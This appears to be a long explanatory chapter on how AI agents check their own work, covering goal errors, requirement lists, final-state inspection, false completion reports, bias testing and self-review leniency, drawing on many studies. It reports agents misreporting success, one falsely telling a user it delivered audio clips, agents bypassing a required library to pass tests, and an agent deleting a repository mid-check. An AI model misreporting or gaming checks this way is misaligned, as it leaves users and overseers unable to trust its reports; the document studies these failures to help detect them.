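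Results can be far worse without such help. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on checking agents' plans with formal methods. On one benchmark, only 24.8–34.2% of the models' translations from plain language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. Because the translations tend to be well formed, the verifier accepts them and may then certify a plan against a requirement nobody stated. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because the benchmark concerns plans rather than programs and the review gives the evidence for seven of its nine main claims the lowest certainty rating.

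If the specification for the invoice job defined the euro amount as dollars divided by today's rate, the verifier could prove that the script follows that definition for every invoice. The proof would rule out arithmetic errors, but every dollar amount would still be wrong. The specification would, however, put the exchange-rate assumption in a single line, where someone who knows the company's policy could find it without reading the script.

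## Checking whether the request was met

Tests and proofs miss a goal error if the agent based them on a misreading of the request. To find the error, the agent has to reread the request.

### Why a goal error causes no error message

A computer reports an error when it can't carry out an instruction. It can send a reminder to a customer with an open dispute, so the invoice job finishes without an error. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) studied this problem in business software. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, a program for managing sales, stock, purchasing and staff, and gave an agent 20 jobs of increasing difficulty. In one, two customers needed 40 and 30 office chairs within set deadlines and budgets, and the rules required a gross margin of at least 25%. The agent used either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 and did each job by writing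 and running scripts. A program then compared the company's database with the correct end state.

On ten easy jobs, the agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably scored above 80%. On harder ones it began to break rules. One policy allowed orders only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent's script selected vendors by words in their names, such as "American" or "Northern". Another policy required days off to be consecutive, but the agent scheduled them separately. In a third job, the agent had to scrap circuit boards with condensation damage. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched for a storage location that didn't exist, and concluded that someone had already thrown them away.

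None of these scripts crashed. Ivanov and colleagues blame uneven feedback for the missed errors. A wrong field name raises an exception, so the agent notices and corrects it. Odoo also rejects some invalid entries, but it has no rule against buying from the wrong country. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not the result was right. The study gives no count of these reports, and its models date from 2025 and had little documentation, so it is better evidence of how goal errors escape notice than of how often current agents make them.

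In logs of real work, coding agents often seem to do something other than what was asked. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had broken an explicit instruction in 38.33% of the episodes and misread the developer's intention in 26.95%, while faulty code played a part in 17.82%. (An episode can belong to several categories.) One developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages to click through, and got a page that kept loading as the user scrolled. The figures probably understate faulty code, because developers often fix small coding errors without mentioning them. In 44.10% of the misreadings, the request had left out something important, so rereading it would not have been enough to catch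 the mistake.

### Splitting the request into requirements

The invoice request contains several conditions in one sentence, and an agent that only asks itself whether the result is what the user wanted can easily miss one. *VeriCUA* (2026), a system for checking agents that operate computers and phones, therefore has a model first split the task into separate requirements. Each requirement must be a single fact about the end state, regardless of how the agent reached it. "All" means every item, and names and values must match exactly. The model marks each requirement as hard (the task fails without it) or soft, and it may not invent requirements.

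For the invoice job, the result might look like this:

| Requirement | Evidence that settles it | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains every unpaid June invoice and nothing else | A comparison with the payment records in both directions | The script ran without an error |
| The euro amounts are right | A recalculation at the rate that company policy requires | Every row has a euro sign |
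| The oldest invoice comes first | The order of the dates in the finished file | The script contains a sort command |
| Each customer on the list without an open dispute has one draft reminder, and no one else has any | A comparison of the drafts with the list and the dispute register | The number of drafts looks plausible |
| The reminders are still drafts | The folder of sent messages | The agent's statement that it sent nothing |

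Writing these rows shows where the request is ambiguous. "Leaving out customers with an open dispute" could apply to the list as well as to the reminders, and "June's invoices" could mean the ones issued in June or due in June. The agent can't write a checkable requirement without choosing an interpretation, so this is a good time to ask the user. Asking now also takes less work than asking after the agent has written the script.

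The table includes the exchange rate rule even though it isn't in the request. *Veritas* (2026), a system in which a coding agent writes checking programs for other agents' tasks, has a separate mechanism for requirements that come from an organisation's policy rather than the task. *Veritas* also limits each check to evidence that will be available. If no evidence can settle a requirement, the checking program has to mark it as unchecked. An agent without access to the dispute register should do the same, even if all the letters look fine.

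A list like this can direct an agent to a requirement that its earlier check missed. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the links of a network had to point in a particular direction. The agent, running on MiniMax-M2.5, inspected its output files and counted their rows but overlooked the direction. When the researchers added an instruction to verify the work, the agent went back to that requirement, corrected the files and passed. But the average effect was small. Across seven models and two sets of coding tasks, adding the instruction changed accuracy by between −1.1 and +3.9 points.

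An agent checking its work should take the list of requirements from the request, because a list drawn from its own account of the work will leave out whatever it forgot. Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by having a separate model review the work, guided either by the task's requirements alone or by the requirements plus the agent's assumptions and claims. The average gain from using the requirements alone was 1.0 to 1.5 points larger in three of four comparisons but 2.2 points smaller in the fourth, so the experiment supports the rule only weakly.

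### Inspecting the final state

After running a command, an agent can take the reply as proof that the command had its intended effect. A safer method is to write down what should be true afterwards and then look. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls such a statement a *postcondition*. For an action that records an invoice in a database, it is:

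C(S′) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is the requested one] ∧ [its amount is the requested one]

S′ is the state after the action, and ∧ means "and". C is 1 if all three parts are true and 0 otherwise. A check for the row alone would pass an invoice with the wrong amount. The software can't derive the postcondition from the command alone, so someone who knows the job has to supply it.

When an agent's account disagrees with the actual state, *Veritas* always goes by the state. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database will show whether it did.

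*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) suggests how much this rule can help. Agents had to bring a system into a required state within 30 seconds and report when they had done so. In one set of trials, 21 reports of completion were false, including five in which the system reached the state, but after the deadline. Accepting a report only if the system was in the required state at that moment left one false completion in 56 trials.

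The inspection also has to come after the last change. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) points out that evidence from an earlier revision may not hold for the code that the agent delivers. Even a check can change the result. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, an agent on Qwen3.7-Max had set up a code repository that published a website automatically. Following the instruction to verify its work, it deleted the repository to prepare for another test, and the publishing script was lost with it. The agent rebuilt the repository but failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction.

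An agent that controls a robot can complete an action without reaching the goal. For example, the robot's arm can stop exactly where the agent told it to without holding the object it was supposed to pick up. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 25 robot-control tasks and compared their claims with the results of a hidden program that checked the physical outcome. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 3 of its 20 failed attempts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 38 with one agent framework and 11 of 41 with another. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents often declared success even though the failure was observable, and that checking each action did not guarantee that the whole task was complete.

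### Comparing the work with an outside reference

After inspecting the final state, the agent still needs to know what it should have produced. Software often has an outside reference, such as a published standard, an official test suite or the program being replaced. If there is another program, the agent can run a *differential comparison*, giving both programs the same input and comparing the outputs, without anyone having to work out the right answer beforehand.

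In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) studied what agents check their work against on long jobs. Their benchmark has 69 tasks with 574 steps in total. Each task is a chain of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a request about the same program. One chain starts with an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and brings it up to version 5.5. The agent has two to four hours for each step and continues from the code it left after the previous one. Hidden checks grade each step against a source independent of the benchmark, such as the official Lua test suites or recordings of how the original program behaved. Each of nine models attempted every task four times.

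The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the steps but completed the whole task in only 18.5% of attempts. Of the 69 tasks, 38 were not completed by any model. Across all models, agents passed 70.2% of steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of steps that followed a failed one. Some of that gap must come from the difficulty of the tasks, but it also suggests that leaving a requirement unmet makes later steps more likely to fail.

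The agents rarely ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. To find out why the agents stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify the final reports from a sample of 2,157 steps. The classifier was not told which model had written each report or whether the step had passed.

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Reports completion and names no shortcoming | 52% |
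| Names a failing check, a missing feature or another unresolved problem | 26% |
| Gives the time limit as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| Missing | 19% |

For the agents that named a problem, the review had worked, but they stopped without fixing the problem, with a median of 66 minutes left.

Agents also reported completion without reservation in 73% of the steps that they passed. If we count such a report as a pass and everything else as an alarm, the detection rate is 48%, the false alarm rate is 27% and Youden's J is 0.21. Overall, 35% of steps were correct, compared with 43% of those that agents reported as complete without reservation.

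The value of the report depended heavily on the model:

| Model | All steps that failed | Steps that failed after an unreserved report of completion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| All nine models | 65% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

The two Claude models named a gap in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. When the Claude models mention no problems, that is therefore better evidence that there are none, although one in four reports from the best model was still wrong.

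Strict grading inflates these numbers somewhat. A step fails if any single check fails. About a fifth of the steps ask for faster code, and on those the agent must also beat the speed of a reference solution. In 88.2% of the failures on these steps, the code produced correct output but was too slow, so some of the agents' mistaken reports were about code that worked.

### What the passing runs compared with

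Zeng and colleagues compared passing and failing runs of the same step. The runs lasted about equally long, with a median ratio of 1.05 for the same model and step. They differed mainly in what the agents had checked their work against.

One task was to build software for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In a run that passed, Claude Opus 5.5 found and built BoGo, a test suite for TLS implementations, and fixed the bugs it exposed. In a run that failed, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against OpenSSL, an existing TLS program. Both runs used an outside reference, but that is not enough if the comparison doesn't cover the behaviour that matters.

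In another task, two agents modernising a web application upgraded the same software library from version 2.0 to 5.1, which changed how the application handled two web requests. One agent compared the result with the original application, noticed the difference, undid the upgrade and passed. The other, GPT-6 Astra, did not make this comparison and failed. Nobody had asked GPT-6 Astra for the upgrade, so a test based on its own plan would not have been designed to catch the change.

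The reference an agent checks its work against can barely cover the part the agent got wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but got the size of floats (elements that text flows around) wrong. Only two public tests covered float layout, compared with 22 hidden ones.

These cases fit the idea that an agent's own tests repeat its misreading of the task, but they don't prove that outside references caused the successful runs to pass. Zeng and colleagues chose them as illustrations and don't report how many passing and failing runs used a reference. The agents that looked for a reference may also have done better work in general.

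An agent can have good evidence of an error and still dismiss it in favor of a weaker source. On one task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required 0. It accepted the result because the code from the previous release did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the order of the arguments in an email command to match a test it had written, although the test contradicted the official standard in its workspace. A user can prevent some of these errors by stating in the request which source takes precedence, for instance that the standard overrides both inherited code and the agent's tests.

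### When the reference covers only part of the request

Giving an agent an official test suite can cause a different goal error. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two versions of GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild a data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces. The agents had to reproduce the table's behaviour in Angular, a different framework, as a library of parts that other developers could reuse. The instructions ruled out a monolithic demo.

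The researchers had 222 tests of the table's behaviour, and the original passed them all. A library does nothing visible on its own, so the tests ran in a browser on a small demo application that used it. Some agents could run the tests while they worked. They saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. There were 18 runs, three for each model in each of three conditions.

Ma and colleagues also examined whether the demo used the library for selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table.

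| Condition | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the tests | 165–189 tests passed; library in use in all 3 runs | 148–173 passed; library in use in all 3 runs |
| Tests available, with a warning that they are not the goal | 222 passed; library in use in all 3 runs | 161–222 passed; library bypassed in 2 runs |
| Tests available, without the warning | 222 passed; library bypassed in 2 runs | 221–222 passed; library bypassed in all 3 runs |

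("Bypassed" means that for at least one of the four functions, the demo contained its own code and the library was either unused or lacked the function.)

Agents without access to the tests delivered real libraries, but with 33 to 74 behaviours missing or wrong. Their own unit tests didn't cover the interactive behaviour. Agents with access scored almost perfectly, except in the GPT-5.5 run where the agent never ran the tests and passed 161. But in seven of the twelve runs with access, the agent put some of the working code in the demo, where nobody could reuse it.

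To confirm this, the researchers replaced the library's code for a function with code that does nothing and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the library had contributed nothing to them. In a Claude run with the same perfect score, the same change broke 12 of the 29. This check is useful whenever a particular component is required to do the work, because removing that component should break something.

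The agents didn't mention the problem in their final messages. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported that it had implemented the table, including standalone parts, and that 222 tests had passed, but it had delivered a single file of 1,758 lines and no library.

The tests were a reliable check of the table's behaviour, but they didn't cover the requirement that the code be reusable. An agent that checked that requirement separately would have needed other evidence, such as a second small application that uses the library. The experiment covers only one task and two agents, so we can't infer from it how often this happens elsewhere. The researchers had to write the demo applications for the runs without test access, which may have slightly affected those scores.

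### How often the final report is wrong

Most users don't inspect the final state. They read the agent's message, which makes the message part of the work that needs checking.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared such messages with the database in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, 1,730 of which failed. The agent told the customer that it had completed the action in 45% of the failed airline jobs and 47% of the failed retail jobs. In telecom jobs, where the simulated customer could also check the state, the figure was 3%. The possibility of being checked may explain the difference, but the telecom jobs also differed in other ways. Advani classified the messages by their wording, and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

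Asking another model to read the conversation was much less reliable than checking the database. Advani tested five models as judges and measured how often they rated a randomly chosen false claim of success as more suspicious than a true one. Guessing would score 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the job.

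In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real software projects with the logs of the work that preceded them. In 162 of the reports (37.24%), at least one claim conflicted with the logs or went beyond what they could support, and 57 reports contained three or more such claims. A missing test alone didn't count against a claim. This measure is broader than Advani's, because a report can misdescribe a job that succeeded.

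To see what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues collected cases in which a user had challenged a report and the agent had admitted the mistake. They classified 339 claims from these cases:

| Problem with the claim | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| It overstates how much of the task succeeded | 69.3% |
| It misreports a number, an action or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| It gives an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12.4% |
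| It credits real work or evidence to the wrong place or version | 8.3% |

A few claims fall into more than one group. The collection contains only mistakes that a user noticed and the agent admitted, so less noticeable mistakes may follow a different pattern.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the changes to the wrong repository, so the change request the user was waiting for was unchanged. Another agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. Both agents had real test or health check results, but those results didn't support what they reported.

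Correcting a false claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.57 minutes, because a few cases took much longer. These figures include finishing or repairing the work as well as correcting the report.

In Tang and colleagues' larger study, 22.58% of the episodes in which a developer objected involved an inaccurate self-report. In 27.56% of those, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, and typically reported that it had followed it. Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of episodes with an inaccurate report rose, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The rise was also not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analysed code editors and command-line tools separately. The data do suggest that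 agents' reports have improved more slowly than their code.

Most corrections followed a developer's objection. In the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem after an objection in 91.49% and without one in 2.99%. The method exaggerates this contrast because the sample includes only episodes in which a developer objected at some point. Yang and colleagues drew their cases from part of the same data, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

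Training may do little to discourage false reports. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two training runs in which an agent tried to deliver audio clips before it had permission, and the tool refused. In one run the agent admitted the failure, while in the other it told the user that it had delivered the clips. In both runs the agent later obtained permission and delivered the clips, and it earned the full reward because the automatic check covered only the final state. Checking the final state is the right way to judge the work, but judging the report also requires comparing it with what had happened by the time the agent wrote it.

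### Checking the report against the work records

Yang and colleagues built a tool, FaithDetector, to make that comparison. It uses GPT-6 Astra to pick out the checkable claims in a report, look for the relevant log entries, and mark each claim as faithful or unfaithful, with reasons. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll". The tool found that the saved code loaded more entries only when the user clicked a button.

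The researchers tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. Their main measure, macro-F1, builds on F1, which combines the precision of the tool's alarms with its recall, another name for the detection rate (here counted by claim):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 for unfaithful claims is 88.91%, based on a precision of 90.93% and a recall of 86.98%. The F1 for faithful claims is 97.21%, and macro-F1, the plain average of the two, is 93.06%. This average gives the rarer unfaithful claims as much weight as the faithful ones. Without equal weighting, a tool that never flagged a claim could still score well.

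When the same model was given the same reports and logs and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims, its macro-F1 was 80.42% and it caught only 59.71% of them. Checking each claim for specific kinds of mistakes therefore seems to help a great deal, although the experiment doesn't show which part of the procedure made the difference. The researchers based both the tool and its test on their own judgement of what counts as unfaithful, so other reviewers might score the tool lower.

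FaithDetector can check only what the logs contain. The test left out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the logs, since checking those would require looking at the actual system. The tool was also sometimes too strict. When an agent claimed that an installation command had created a file, the tool flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

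An agent can make all of this easier by attaching the evidence to the report. Yang and colleagues suggest that, for each important claim, the agent state the version it applies to, the conditions of the check and what remains unchecked. They haven't tested whether such reports lead to better decisions. In the invoice job, the agent might write that it compared the list with the payment records, converted every amount at the rate in the company's policy, and could not open the dispute register. The accountant would then know to check the register before sending any reminders.

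## Checking the work for bias

Attaching evidence to the report wouldn't reveal the bias error in the invoice job. Every reminder could go to the right customer with the right amount while customers with foreign names still got harsher letters. An agent can also show bias by relying on a stereotype, collecting evidence for only one side of a question, or describing the same facts in kinder words for one person than for another.

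### Why a single item rarely shows bias

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) describes two loan applications that differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each decision looks defensible alone. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When changing the religion reversed the decision, the model cited religion as a factor in only 12.4% of its responses.

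Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal bias in its decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet made a different decision when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

A pattern across many decisions can show what a single one hides. Suppose an agent screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups and passes 50 from the first and 30 from the second. It gives a plausible reason for every rejection. The standard error of the 20-point gap, which measures how much such a gap varies by chance, is:

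√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100 + 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.068, or 6.8 points

The 20-point gap is almost three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 10 applicants per group, of whom 5 and 3 pass, the standard error is about 21 points, and the same gap could easily be due to chance. Equal pass rates in such a small batch wouldn't show that the agent was fair, either.

Even with the larger batch, the agent can't tell what caused the difference, since applicants in the first group may have had more relevant experience. To find out whether group membership itself affected the decisions, the agent has to change only the applicant's group.

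### Four checks, applied to the reminders

| Check | What it can detect | Would it find the harsher reminders? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to avoid bias | Open stereotypes, if the model recognises them | Probably not, because each letter is legitimate alone |
| Have the model critique its work against written principles | Anything in a single item that breaks a stated principle | Only if a principle covers when to threaten legal action |
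| Rerun a case with only the name or group changed | The effect of that one attribute | Yes, with several drafts for each name |
| Compare results across a batch | A gap between groups, whatever its cause | Yes, with enough letters to customers who are equally late |

For the third check, the agent would rewrite the reminder to Yılmaz, changing the name to Miller and keeping the invoice the same. Because the wording varies between drafts, the agent needs several drafts for each name. If 8 of 10 drafts to Yılmaz threaten legal action and 1 of 10 to Miller does, the gap is 70 percentage points, with a standard error of about 16.

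If the company had a rule allowing legal threats only for invoices more than 60 days late, the reviewer could catch the error with less work, because the letter to Yılmaz alone would show that the agent broke the rule. A general principle such as "treat all customers fairly" wouldn't make the check easier, because the reviewer can't tell from one letter how the agent treated other customers.

### Telling a model to be fair

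Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, tested models on questions that invite a stereotype. In one, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a cab, and the model has to identify which of them was uncomfortable with the phone. The correct answer is that it can't be determined from the text. The largest model's bias score fell by 84% when the researchers asked for an unbiased answer and had the model first reason about how to give one.

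The same instructions could overcorrect. In a test on admission to a law school course, they turned a 3-point disadvantage for Black students into a 7-point advantage. The instructions also came before the answer, so the experiment tested preventing bias more than reviewing a finished answer for it.

A year later, Liu, Mao and colleagues argued in *Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) that this kind of correction is superficial. They measured the toxicity of the internal activations of Mistral 7B, a small model, on a scale from 0 to 2, and the instructions changed it by only about 0.05. They concluded that the instructions help the model find a more acceptable answer without removing the bias behind it. On multiple-choice questions, all the improvement came from the first round of instructions.

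This evidence is limited because it comes from one small model, and a small internal change may be enough to make the output fair. But a superficial correction might well fail when the setting changes, and Karvonen and Marks found that this happened when they tested four anti-bias instructions on résumé screening. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. When the researchers added company details from Meta's careers page, three leading models favoured Black candidates by 6–9 points despite the instructions. Having the models reason before deciding removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

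Asking a model to correct its answer can make the answer worse. In *Self-Debias* (2026), Feng, Zhao and colleagues had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters review and revise their answers. Average scores across six fairness tests and two general ones fell by 6.5 to 13.5 points, although a few individual scores rose. In a separate experiment, the researchers started the models' reasoning with a stereotype, such as the claim that a male candidate is the better choice for chief executive because the job requires dominance. The models wrote "wait", "but" or a similar word in 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, but usually still reached the biased conclusion. Training on 20,000 annotated examples stopped the drop in average scores, but self-correction then raised them by only 0.3 to 0.5 points. Larger models may do better.

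A model can also look unbiased because it refuses to judge. *I CAN Debias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of questions. In the first, Daniel and Susan both get hard maths questions in an interview, and the model has to say who is good at maths. It should answer that it can't tell. The second adds that Daniel got every question wrong while Susan did so well that she got the job, so the answer is Susan. A model that always declines would get the first question right and the second wrong.

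### Finding bias in code

If an agent writes a program that makes decisions about people, any bias may be visible in the code. In *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code*, Rabbi, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave models 343 tasks, such as writing a function that selects people suited to journalism. One function selected anyone with a journalism degree except transgender people. To find such cases, the researchers ran each program on invented people who were identical except for one attribute, such as gender or age, and checked whether the results differed.

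Bias appeared in 60.58% of GPT-3.5-turbo's working programs. Telling the model to think step by step and ensure fairness raised this to 72.65%. Of the three other models, all from 2023 or early 2024, only one became less biased with such prompts, and only slightly.

A specific list worked better than a general request. Before any code was written, an agent sorted the attributes into those the task required and those the code must not use. Anything the task didn't clearly call for went on the second list. The reasoning was that leaving out a necessary attribute causes a functional error that a later check can find, whereas wrongly including someone's religion may cause no visible error. Another agent then wrote the code, and a reviewer compared it with the lists and sent any faults for repair. The whole process reduced bias by 65.1% compared with a single agent writing the code. Because the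 agent that wrote the code also saw the lists, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the review. All the agents used GPT-3.5-turbo.

Agents can also run the changed-attribute tests and use the failures to revise their code. In *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation*, Huang (2023) reports that this feedback reduced GPT-4's share of biased programs from 59.88% to 4.79%, while prompting alone had a limited effect.

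Some biased code contains no rule about a group. Bui, Heilmann and colleagues (2026), in *From If-Statements to ML Pipelines*, had models write programs that learn to predict outcomes such as creditworthiness from data. The programs used sensitive attributes such as race in about 88% of cases, compared with about 59% when the models wrote explicit if-statements. Llama 3.3 70B kept 89.1% of the sensitive attributes but only 11.0% of irrelevant ones such as favourite colour, so it wasn't just using every column. In these programs, race is one name in a list of columns, so a reviewer that doesn't know to search for it can easily overlook it. The study counted the attributes used and didn't examine the decisions that followed, so it measured only the risk of discrimination.

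### Changing only the name

When a model makes the decisions, there may be no line of code to inspect. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, therefore gave 14 models pairs of job applications that were identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, answering only "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get an interview. The result depends only on pairs where the two answers differed, since the others show no effect of the name.

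GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 pairs. It favoured the White name in 953 and the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues suggest that later training overcorrected the original bias, but the evidence for a change over time is thin because the comparison includes only one older model. They regard a preference in either direction as unequal treatment.

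Such gaps are far too small to find in one job. In 100 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers would differ in about six, with perhaps four favouring the White name and two the Black name. A company would need roughly 1,000 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the bias. An agent can look for large disparities in its own batch, but finding smaller ones requires a separate test of the system or records from many jobs.

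The test also covers only the attributes somebody thinks to change, and the change may alter more than intended. When Arcuschin and colleagues had a model propose attributes and rewrite the applications, a quality check removed 42% of the proposals. Deleting names doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. Karvonen and Marks found that models treated candidates differently depending on whether a résumé mentioned a historically Black college or a mostly White one.

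Changing the name on a document can also reveal slanted wording. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared nearly a million model-written summaries of 1,073 résumés under different names. The bias came mainly from how the summaries evaluated the candidates, and it affected later hiring judgements. A reviewer who only checked the facts in a summary against the résumé would miss this bias.

### One-sided evidence in research reports

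Most of these results come from single answers, and there is little evidence on agents that carry out whole jobs. There is some reason to expect different results for agents. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), models such as GPT-4o showed little bias when answering direct questions, but the decisions of simulated agents running on them differed clearly between social groups.

Agents that search for documents and write research reports can introduce bias by reading an unrepresentative selection. A report can ignore most of the opposing evidence even when every citation supports its sentence. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Search Shapes Conclusions* with a public research agent on 36 questions. For each question, they gave the agent a fixed collection of documents, once with the supporting documents ranked first and once with the opposing ones first. Each document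 had a score from −1 (opposes the claim) to 1 (supports it), so the researchers could compare the scores of the documents the agent read with those of the whole collection.

After two documents, the average score of the documents the agent had read was 0.57 away from the collection's average. Reversing the ranking moved that average by 0.58. In 49% of runs, it fell into a different category (for, against or neutral) from the whole collection. What the agent read also influenced its later searches. By the fourth search, 63.9% of the paired runs used different queries.

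Xiao and colleagues used a statistical correction to reduce the error from 0.57 to 0.23. The correction predicts the score of every document in the collection, then adjusts the prediction using the documents the agent read and its recorded chance of selecting each one. The prediction alone reduced the error to 0.24, so the adjustment added little accuracy here. An agent searching the open web usually lacks both a complete collection and those recorded chances. It could still apply the experiment's basic idea by searching again for evidence against its conclusion and checking whether the conclusion changes. The study didn't test whether this makes reports more balanced. Its benchmark also weighted every document equally, although a balanced report should give strong studies more weight than weak ones.

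### Which differences are unfair

A batch comparison and a changed-name test can give different results because they measure different things. In the screening example, the agent might reject anyone with a break in their employment, whatever their name. If such breaks are more common in the second group, perhaps because more of its members took time off to raise children, changing the names would not change the decisions, and the 20-point gap between the groups would remain. Whether that gap is unfair depends on whether the job requires continuous employment.

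New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires the group figures, including the impact ratio. This ratio is one group's pass rate divided by the highest group's (here 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6). *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that employers can't tell from these figures which decisions or factors caused the disparity. Its method tests each decision by changing the applicant's attributes. Employers may need both, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an earlier argument that no single metric resolves bias in automated hiring.

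Treating groups the same can be a mistake. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the US military draft, which applies to men and not women, so a correct answer about it has to distinguish between them. Across ten models, they found that existing methods of reducing bias could make models worse at recognising such differences. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models may be able to recognise these differences but fall back on the easier rule of treating everyone the same.

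The letters in the invoice job could differ in this way for a legitimate reason. The law in one customer's country might require a formal warning before the company can charge interest. That customer's letter would have to sound harsher than Miller's, and a check for identical letters would wrongly flag it as biased. The agent can't tell this difference from bias by comparing the letters, so it needs access to the legal requirement or a company policy that states it.

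## Leniency towards one's own work, and what a separate reviewer changes

The agent that drafted the reminder letters, another run of the same model, or a model from another company could compare them. A reviewer may be too lenient because the work is its own, or because it would have made the same mistake. Users can change the reviewer in four ways, which they can combine.

| Change | What the reviewer sees | Problem it might solve |
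|---|---|---|
| A later message in the same conversation | The request, the agent's work so far and a question about the result | The agent never stopped to check |
| A fresh context | The request and the work, both in the user's message | The reviewer treats the work as its own |
| An instruction to find faults | Either of the above, with "find the bugs" in place of "is this correct?" | The reviewer looks for reasons to approve |
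| A different model | The request and the work | The reviewer shares the author's misconceptions |

### The same patch in a different place

A chat model's prompt marks which text came from the user and which came from the model. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether moving a piece of work from one part to the other changes its rating. They had models write patches for issues from SWE-bench, the collection behind SWE-bench Verified, in a single pass and without running anything. The model then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale in one of three settings:

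- **Same turn.** The model writes the patch and the rating in one reply.
- **Next turn.** The patch stands in the conversation as the model's previous reply, and the user asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context.** The patch is in the user's message, and there is no earlier conversation.

Khullar and colleagues used the official tests to identify correct patches, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated them from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose a reviewer gives three correct invoice lists 9, 8 and 6 points and two wrong ones 7 and 3. The correct list scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

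Adding a point to every rating would let more wrong lists reach a fixed pass mark, but it wouldn't change the AUROC. The AUROC falls only if the reviewer is more lenient with wrong work than with correct work, as it was here.

| Where the patch appeared | AUROC | Approximate best Youden's J |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.61 |

(The last column is a rough conversion. It assumes that the ratings of correct and wrong patches follow bell curves of equal width, and that the user chooses the best pass mark.)

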